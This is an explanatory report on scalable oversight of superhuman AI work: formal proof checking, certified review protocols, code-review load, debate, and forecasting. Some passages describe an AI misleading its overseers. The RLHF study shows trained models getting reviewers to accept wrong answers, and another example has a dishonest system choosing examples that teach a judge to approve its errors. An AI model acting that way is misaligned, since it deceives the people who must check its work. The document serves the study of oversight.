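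Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard had no reason to think the other Lean statements were wrong, but by mid-November many of them had not been compared with the papers.

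The reviewer also has to look at the axioms. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose a member of any collection that isn't empty.
- When a construction treats related objects as the same, they become equal.

Someone could add the desired conclusion to Lean's three standard axioms and then "prove" it in one step. The code would compile, but the added axiom would appear in Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof.

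For software, the reviewer also has to read the limits on what was proved. One of Anthropic's results shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, can't crash with a memory error. The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a fixed size. The original seL4 proof similarly assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly.

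### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

AI systems often supply two versions of a proof, one in Lean and one in ordinary language for people to read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that verifying the Lean version doesn't verify the ordinary-language version.

Researchers gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

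Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. One step of the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The written claim is stronger and is proved differently, so Lean has not checked that step as written. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and the mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean verified.

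They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, and a person can still compare one lemma with its formal version. But someone has to make that comparison for every step readers will rely on. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the written version. For a reviewer who wants to know why it is true, the Lean check doesn't show whether the explanation is correct.

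### Correct before anyone understands it

Scholze understood his own theorem better after the volunteers had formalised it, because their work made him realise that the central idea was to turn a difficult problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. He learned this because people worked through the proof by hand and discussed what they found, which nobody has to do when an AI system writes the Lean code overnight.

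Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, addressed this loss in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published on 11 September. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because solving one required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. AI companies now announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the ideas or credit earlier work. The signatories fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

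The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that mathematicians have never understood everything they use. They routinely cite theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, a formally verified machine proof is another result mathematicians can build on, and they can choose which results are worth the effort of understanding.

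In a second response, Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but also blames universities and journals. Doğan argues that these institutions have rewarded people for the number of papers they produce, so it would be odd to blame machines for becoming very efficient at the same task.

Nguyen's comparison is strongest for someone who only wants to use a result. An engineer who runs a verified library doesn't need to follow the proof, as long as the theorem covers how the library will run. The comparison is weaker for research. When mathematicians cite a theorem they don't fully understand, somebody has usually understood each part of its proof and can say which ideas might work elsewhere. Nobody could do that for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it was released. Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years.

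In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise much more mathematics, but they don't want it rushed. They warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Unchecked definitions could cause such damage. If thousands of later theorems rely on a definition that an AI system wrote and nobody read, a mistake in it will change the meaning of all those theorems, and the kernel will still accept their proofs.

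## Do the checks fit into one reviewer's time?

A proof assistant can check millions of steps, but a person judging the pieces of an argument would tire before checking that many. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the reviewer is fallible and also has time for only a limited number of checks.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

Zhang and colleagues call a review *certified* if known bounds guarantee that it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI system defends the claim, and rejects an honestly defended true claim with probability at most γ. Both limits are set in advance.

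In each round, the reviewer chooses a check, the AI system supplies the details, and the reviewer carries out the check. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. Each passed check raises a score that starts at 1, and the reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the limit on false acceptance. If the limit is 5%, the score must reach 20.

Two numbers determine how much a pass raises the score. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the reviewer carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer does so. A false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and each pass divides the score by this upper bound. A failure reduces the score to zero, so if the claim is false, the score can't rise on average. In the same way, a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds has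 at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20.

Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because a true claim has to pass every check. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, each check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check. With limits of 10% on false acceptance and 20% on false rejection, any review of 2 to 11 checks is certified. With weaker checks or a less reliable reviewer, there may be no number of checks that meets both limits.

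### An error budget for 20 requirements

Suppose a claim is true only if all 20 requirements on a list hold. The reviewer judges each requirement correctly 99% of the time, rejects the claim at the first apparent failure, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim.

| How the reviewer checks | Broken requirements if the claim is false | Checks | Chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
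| Random draws, with repeats | 1 | 59 | 55% |
| Every requirement once | 1 | 20 | 82% |
| Random draws, with repeats | 5 | 11 | 90% |

The figure of 59 assumes that the reviewer never misses a broken requirement. If the reviewer can miss one, the score after 59 passes is 19.99, so by the formula the reviewer needs a 60th check. When only one requirement is broken, drawing requirements at random is worse than going through the list, because the reviewer keeps drawing ones that have already passed. Sampling helps when a false claim must have many flaws, as with robust computations.

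When true claims are wrongly rejected, the strict rejection rule is the main cause. If the reviewer takes a second look at each apparent failure, and mistakes on the two looks are independent, a true claim survives all 20 checks 99.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a claim with one broken requirement rises from about 1% to 2%, which is still within the limit. On a true claim, the reviewer needs an average of one extra look in every five reviews.

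Longer lists quickly require more checks than a reviewer has time for. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is 90% reliable and has time for 20 checks. Reaching the 5% limit with random draws would take 332 checks. If the reviewer spends four checks in five following up suspicious entries, the number rises to 1,663, because those follow-ups don't count toward the guarantee.

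### Several light checks or one heavy one

Splitting an argument makes each check easier but leaves less time for each. Zhang and colleagues model this trade-off by assuming that a reviewer carries out a check correctly with probability f × e^(−load/r). The load is the amount of material the reviewer has to read and keep in mind, f rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise. Several light checks work better than one heavy check only if their loads are low enough to make up for the divided effort and the extra chances to reject a true claim. An expert may do just as well with one heavy check.

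Their numerical example is a claim that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The reviewer could do the whole multiplication, or could pick a random column t of 0s and 1s and check whether A × (B × t) equals C × t, a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the AI system gives the last entry as 9. With t = (1, 1), the two sides are (8, 18) and (8, 19), so the test catches the error. With t = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10), so the test misses it. In general, each test catches a wrong product at least half the time.

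For tables with 20 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with one full multiplication, using the same total effort:

| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Certified at 5% and 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

This advantage depends on loads that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They gave the full multiplication a load of 0.20 and each test a load between 0.010 and 0.014. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would also qualify and would accept more true claims than the five tests. They also assumed that, apart from the effect of load, a reviewer who spends a fifth of the effort on a check is just as reliable.

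No people took part in the paper's simulations either. One language model defended its answers and another questioned it, without using the prescribed checks or the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision were 93.5% accurate, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of wrong initial answers without revision, but only 25% of right ones.

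### What reviewers miss in a few minutes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model or a program that imitates the ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects reviewers with little time. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

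After the training, reviewers accepted 65% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41%, when the reward came from a model built for that task. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The models had barely become more accurate. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, but they relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to locate.

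*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these and other problems in one of the question-answering set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

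The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does, but it shows that people with a few minutes can miss many errors. Even before the disputed training, experienced Python programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs. That is far short of the 99% reliability in the error budget, although judging a whole program is harder than doing a leaf check. Wen and colleagues gave every reviewer of the same task the same time limit, so the results don't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

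Training can also make an argument easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave people 45 seconds to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing, people could check its solutions about as well as the original model's. This model was more accurate than the original, but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Developers may have to give up some accuracy to save reviewers time.

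Helping a reviewer can also create mistakes. In an experiment from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the AI system's answers were correct. People caught fewer of the wrong answers when they had supporting information written by a language model than when they had a PDF, but this weakness wasn't visible in their overall scores.

### More code for the same reviewers

At work, the amount of material waiting for review limits how long a reviewer can spend on each item. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its output with AI. It covers 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

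The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of this work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may not show up for years, and He and colleagues couldn't measure either.

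Individual reviewers also change with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026). Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue.

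*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes in open-source AI projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so AI authorship alone may not explain why people review less.

Checking also gets harder as AI systems improve, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. A reviewer who catches 99% of planted mistakes in training might catch far fewer after a month of seeing only correct work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that people who know an AI system's error rate will spend less time checking as it improves, so about as many errors will slip through as before. The paper tested its predictions about checking time only on AI reviewers.

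### Proofs and long reports

Mathematicians who referee AI-written proofs usually have to find a few mistakes. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, assigned two or three mathematicians to each proof in its second batch. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of these proofs, after excluding one system whose proofs contained many errors. Thirteen of the 16 contained errors, averaging fewer than two each (24 in total), so spot checks could easily miss them.

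Long research reports contain more errors to find, but checking each claim can be slow. According to *DeepFact* (2026), one AI-written report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to settle because the evidence is scattered across technical sources. At two hours each, ten such claims would take half a working week. Checkers also became slower and less accurate when they moved to a neighbouring specialism within language-model research.

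Assistance can save a lot of this time. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed research papers in their own areas. With an AI system that compared a paper's claims with evidence, they identified 9.4 known issues per paper in 24.8 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 95.6 minutes without it. However, the system was designed to help, so the result doesn't show how reviewers would do with one that steered them toward passing a bad paper.

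### The work around each question

Debate Query Complexity counts the bits a judge reads, but not the time it takes to understand them. A judge may need an hour to learn what the terms in a debate's final question mean, and then only a minute to answer it. Formal proofs have the same problem. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system whose papers all come with formal proofs, and points out that a mathematician could trust them completely only after learning to read formal statements well.

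The reviewer also has to understand why a piece matters. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that AI-written code is hard to review because they have to work out what it was meant to do and have no human author to ask. One found a few hours of reading it more draining than twice as many hours of writing code. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported that people no longer had time to read and understand the code. Ought's relay players had the same trouble in their ten-minute turns.

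Checking the aggregator can take longer than checking a leaf. For a schedule of ten sessions, Zhang and colleagues list ten availability checks and two checks for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, one for rooms and one for speakers. If the list left out the speaker checks, a schedule could meet every listed requirement and still put one person in two rooms at once. The organiser therefore has to write the list before the AI system can influence it, and confirm that it is complete.

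Using several judges as a safeguard multiplies the reviewing time. When three judges vote on a debate's final question, all three have to learn its terms. If learning them takes an hour and answering takes a minute, the two extra judges add more than two hours of work. A single reviewer can answer the question again in another minute, but will probably repeat any misunderstanding.

Even careful specialists need repeated checks. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated 50 theorems into formal statements and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 translations. For seven other theorems, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

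### What one claim costs

Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct. The reviewer needs an hour to learn the terms, ten minutes to confirm that the steps would establish the claim, and a minute to judge each step. If a proof assistant checks the steps and how they fit together, the reviewer needs only the hour to learn the terms and a minute for each line of the statement and its definitions.

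These times are illustrative, and they assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Random sampling allows a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and never draws the same step twice. Debate reduces the judging time from 1,000 minutes to one minute, but the total time falls only by a factor of 15 because the preparation time is still needed.

| Method | Steps a person judges | Human time per claim | Assumption |
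|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | 1,000 | 17 hours 50 minutes | The reviewer stays accurate for more than two working days |
| Random sampling, if one flaw is enough | 950 | 17 hours | The AI system can't predict which steps the reviewer will check |
| Random sampling, if a false claim needs 100 flaws | 29 | 1 hour 39 minutes | No false claim can get by with fewer flaws |
| Debate | 1 | 1 hour 11 minutes | An honest opponent can find the flaw and point to it |
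| Proof assistant, with a one-line statement | 0 | 1 hour 1 minute | A formal proof exists, and others have checked the library's definitions |
| Proof assistant, with 5,600 lines of new definitions | 0 | About 94 hours | A formal proof exists, and the reviewer notices any wrong definition |

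## Which superhuman arguments resist being split up?

A reviewer can check an argument piece by piece only if its conclusion depends on steps. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One can reason step by step, as in logic or calculation, or learn from data and generalise, as a doctor does who recognises a rash after seeing thousands. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that AI systems will probably have their main advantage in the second kind, because they can learn facts about the world that people haven't learned.

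### Being right without a checkable argument

An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer and still be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think this is common. The expert uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and often trusts them because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

Forecasts are a good example of arguments that resist being split up. Suppose an AI system estimates an 8% chance that a government will fall by March. It cites three facts: the coalition has a majority of four, similar coalitions rarely collapse in winter, and a difficult budget vote is due in February. A person can confirm all three and still not know whether they justify an estimate of 8% or 20%, because the system learned how much weight to give them from a great many other cases.

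In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won it before. On ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasts, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and typical *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, 68.9. The two groups answered different questions in different years, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

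A direct contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

People can score these forecasts without judging any of the reasoning. Suppose one system's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, while an overconfident system's come true only 80% of the time. If an overseer checks 100 such forecasts from each system and trusts a system when at least 86 came true, the overseer will wrongly distrust the first system about 7% of the time and wrongly trust the second about 8% of the time. The overseer can learn very little from a single forecast, because an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in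 ten.

Harford finds forecasting tests attractive because experts and language models are both good at giving plausible justifications. A good forecasting record gives an overseer a reason to trust the next forecast, but it doesn't let them check it.

### Short for the system, long for us

Other conclusions do have an argument, but it is short only for someone who has the right concepts. Mathematical logic has precise versions of this problem. Suppose the number 1 is "good", and whenever a number is good, so is the next one. To prove that 1,025 is good, someone could apply the rule 1,024 times. Lemmas make the proof much shorter:

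1. If n is good, so is n + 2. (Apply the rule twice.)
2. If n is good, so is n + 4. (Apply the first lemma twice.)
3. If n is good, so is n + 8. (Apply the second lemma twice.)

The tenth lemma covers a jump of 1,024, so the whole proof takes 21 steps.

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. Gerhard Gentzen showed that every cut can be removed, but Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later discovered that removing cuts can make a proof enormously longer, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes. According to *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014), some statements have a proof of length n but no lemma-free proof shorter than a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. For n = 4 the tower equals 65,536, and for n = 5 it has 19,729 digits.

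The philosopher George Boolos found a case that uses the same two rules about good numbers, but the number to be reached is f(5, 5) instead of 1,025. The function f grows so fast that f(5, 5) exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A lemma-free proof would need about f(5, 5) steps, so nobody could write it down, but Boolos's own proof fits on a few pages.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers, which could not solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions:

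- A property is *inductive* if 1 has it and it always passes from one number to the next.
- A pair of numbers x and y is *p* if f(x, y) has every inductive property.

With these definitions, the provers found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves. The definitions matter because they refer to all properties of numbers at once, which ordinary first-order logic can't do. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that allowing lemmas in first-order logic wouldn't help, because the necessary lemma can't be stated there. Similarly, more subclaims in familiar terms may not make up for a concept the judge lacks.

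Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows that stronger assumptions can shorten proofs just as dramatically. Consider the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence were false, it would have a proof shorter than a googolplex of symbols. Checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would disprove the sentence, so the axioms would contradict themselves. Anyone who trusts the extra assumption that the axioms are consistent can therefore prove the sentence in a few lines. Without that assumption, Peano arithmetic can still prove it by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof, but that takes at least a googolplex of symbols.

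These theorems show that a conclusion can have a short argument in one vocabulary but only an unusably long one in another. They don't show how often this happens between AI systems and people. The theorems rely on extreme examples, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* finds that 74% of the cuts in Mathlib organise a proof without shortening it. Software can also look for missing lemmas. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes a method that adds lemmas to a lemma-free proof and can make it exponentially shorter.

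The practical problem is also harder than the analogy suggests. A logician can define "inductive" in one line, and anyone can check how a proof uses it. But a concept a neural network has learned is a pattern in millions of numbers. It may have no definition in words, and the reason to rely on it may be that it has worked on past data.

When an argument needs a long translation into human terms, both the AI system and the judge can miss mistakes in the translation. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from its own reasons for believing the answer. The debater's concepts are then little help in finding a mistake in the translated version.

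### Teaching the judge new concepts

Benzmüller and colleagues closed the gap in Boolos's problem by supplying two definitions, and people can sometimes acquire an AI system's concepts too. Chess is convenient for testing this because programs have long been stronger than any person. It also offers some evidence of a gap between human and AI concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of the network's processing, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later stages, which contribute more to its playing strength.

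Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people chess concepts found in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

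Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

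In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade human players learn to avoid.

The experiment is encouraging evidence that a judge can learn new concepts, but it was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The test of teachability also removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, so the players were taught only from the few that passed. The players were among the best in the world, so the results don't show what a less expert judge could learn.

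Who does the teaching also matters for oversight. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. In chess, players can test a new idea by playing games with it. A judge who learns what counts as a "sound" economic policy from an AI system's examples may have no such test, and a dishonest system could choose examples that teach the judge to approve its mistakes.

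### When every piece looks fine

Some arguments use only familiar concepts but go wrong in how their pieces combine. Suppose an AI system designs the emergency power supply for a hospital and claims that the chance of losing all power in a mains failure is one in 10,000. It offers four subclaims:

- Generator A starts 99% of the time.
- Generator B starts 99% of the time.
- Either generator can power the hospital alone.
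- The chance that both fail is 1% × 1%.

Four engineers each check one subclaim. The first two check the generators' test records, the third adds up the hospital's demand, and the fourth confirms the multiplication. But both generators draw from one fuel tank, and the fuel is contaminated 0.5% of the time, which stops both. The test records already include those failures, so the 99% figure is right for each generator, but the chance that both fail is about one in 200, 50 times the claimed one in 10,000.

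Adding the subclaim that the generators fail independently would expose the mistake. But somebody has to think of adding it, and whoever checks it has to look at both generators together. A design with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might interact. An AI critic with information about the tank could identify the right pair directly.

Interactions like this make an argument harder to split, but not impossible to split. If the parts affect each other only in pairs, a judge never has to consider more than two at once. An argument is hardest to split when the judgement depends on all the parts together, as with the film reviews whose evidence was spread through the text. A piece that keeps all the relevant parts together is then as large as the original.

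In their debates, Barnes and Christiano found a related problem that they called dependent answers. A debater may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which one is false, so asking about each claim separately doesn't reveal that they conflict.

### Learning an unwritten standard

Even a well-split argument ends with a human judgement, and debaters may have to learn from experience what the judge will accept. Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Tosca Lechner and colleagues, treats learning this as the main problem.

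In the model, each round is a debate about a new question. The debaters know that the judge belongs to a certain set of possible judges, but not which one it is. They never see the correct answer, so they have to work out the judge's standard from the verdicts.

The *debate learning dimension*, d, measures how hard this is. It is the smallest limit on wrong answers that debaters can guarantee when they work together and make no random choices, and the judge always applies the standard correctly. If d is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

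Now suppose the judge gives k wrong verdicts. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a set of judges for which any debaters can be made to give a number of wrong answers proportional to d × k. They also describe a method that gives at most 16 × d × k wrong answers on average. In ordinary learning from examples, where the learner sees the answer after each guess, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus a smaller term.

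For example, suppose d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 2% of 10,000 debates, so k is 200. An ordinary learner's error rate would settle near 2%. The debaters could make on the order of 2,000 mistakes, or 20%, although the theorem fixes this figure only up to a constant factor. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because the number of wrong verdicts grows with the number of debates.

Competition can also hinder learning. In one of the paper's examples, debaters who compete to win verdicts can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to find the right answer make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But cooperation removes debate's main protection, which is an opponent with a reason to expose a lie. The paper's theorems also concern specially constructed worst cases, and nobody has measured d for a human judge.

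### Judging something other than the steps

When knowledge doesn't come in steps, an overseer can look for something else to judge, such as the record of past forecasts. But that record covers only questions whose answers eventually become known. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes what happens when decision-makers ask for more than a track record.

Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen if they act, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, nobody can score the forecast. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on conditional questions like this, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

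A conditional forecast may not answer the causal question even if its condition comes true. A weak economy may follow an opposition victory because the economy was already weak and voters were angry about it. A system could then score well by predicting this sequence without identifying what the election caused. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point after changing one thing. Real events can't be replayed this way, so success in *Freeciv* would be only indirect evidence about policy.

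A good record may also fail to carry over to a new subject. According to Alexander, human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

An overseer can instead sample the data behind a statistical claim. Suppose an AI system says that a tumour is probably malignant because 90% of 40,000 earlier scans with the same pattern were of malignant tumours. A doctor could look up what happened to 200 of those patients, chosen at random, and estimate the true share of malignant tumours to within about four percentage points. This tests the figure, but not whether the new scan has the pattern, which the conclusion also depends on. If only the AI system can recognise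 the pattern, the doctor has to trust it on that point.

Barnes and Christiano mention a more ambitious idea called *learning the prior*. People would judge the general assumptions a system has learned, instead of each conclusion it draws from them. The system would search for a written set of assumptions that people find plausible and that predicts the data well. People would then use those assumptions to judge new cases.

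Suppose people consider assumption A ten times as plausible as assumption B before seeing any data. In each of 20 past cases, the actual outcome had a probability of 60% under A and 80% under B. The full set of outcomes is then (0.8/0.6)²⁰, or about 315, times as likely under B as under A. After accounting for B's lower initial plausibility, B is about 32 times as plausible as A.

People could judge an assumption once and use it thousands of times. But a complete statement of what a large model has learned might fill a library, so people would need debate or some other way of splitting it up to judge it. Some of that knowledge may also be impossible to write down. Schut and colleagues taught their chess concepts with examples and doubted that their descriptions captured them fully.

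Specialists can sometimes help even if none of them can identify the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question with one specialist for each option. A heart specialist, for instance, might know only that a patient's illness is not a heart disease. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. Usually it doesn't, which rules out one option.

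These exclusions are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. If there are K options and the system avoids the excluded one a fraction q of the time, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1) × q − (K − 2). For example, if there are four options and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A system that is wrong 30% of the time has three wrong options to land on, so it will land on the excluded one 10% of the time.

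An exclusion carries less information than a correct answer, so for the same precision the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where A is the system's accuracy. In the example, 386 exclusions give the same precision as 100 correct answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the overseer would need 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical, financial and other questions, and also used the estimates to improve AI systems. They generated the exclusions from known answers, so no specialist took part. Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields would overlap. The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one, which many open questions don't have. And it estimates accuracy over a set of questions, so a doctor still wouldn't know whether a particular patient's diagnosis was correct.
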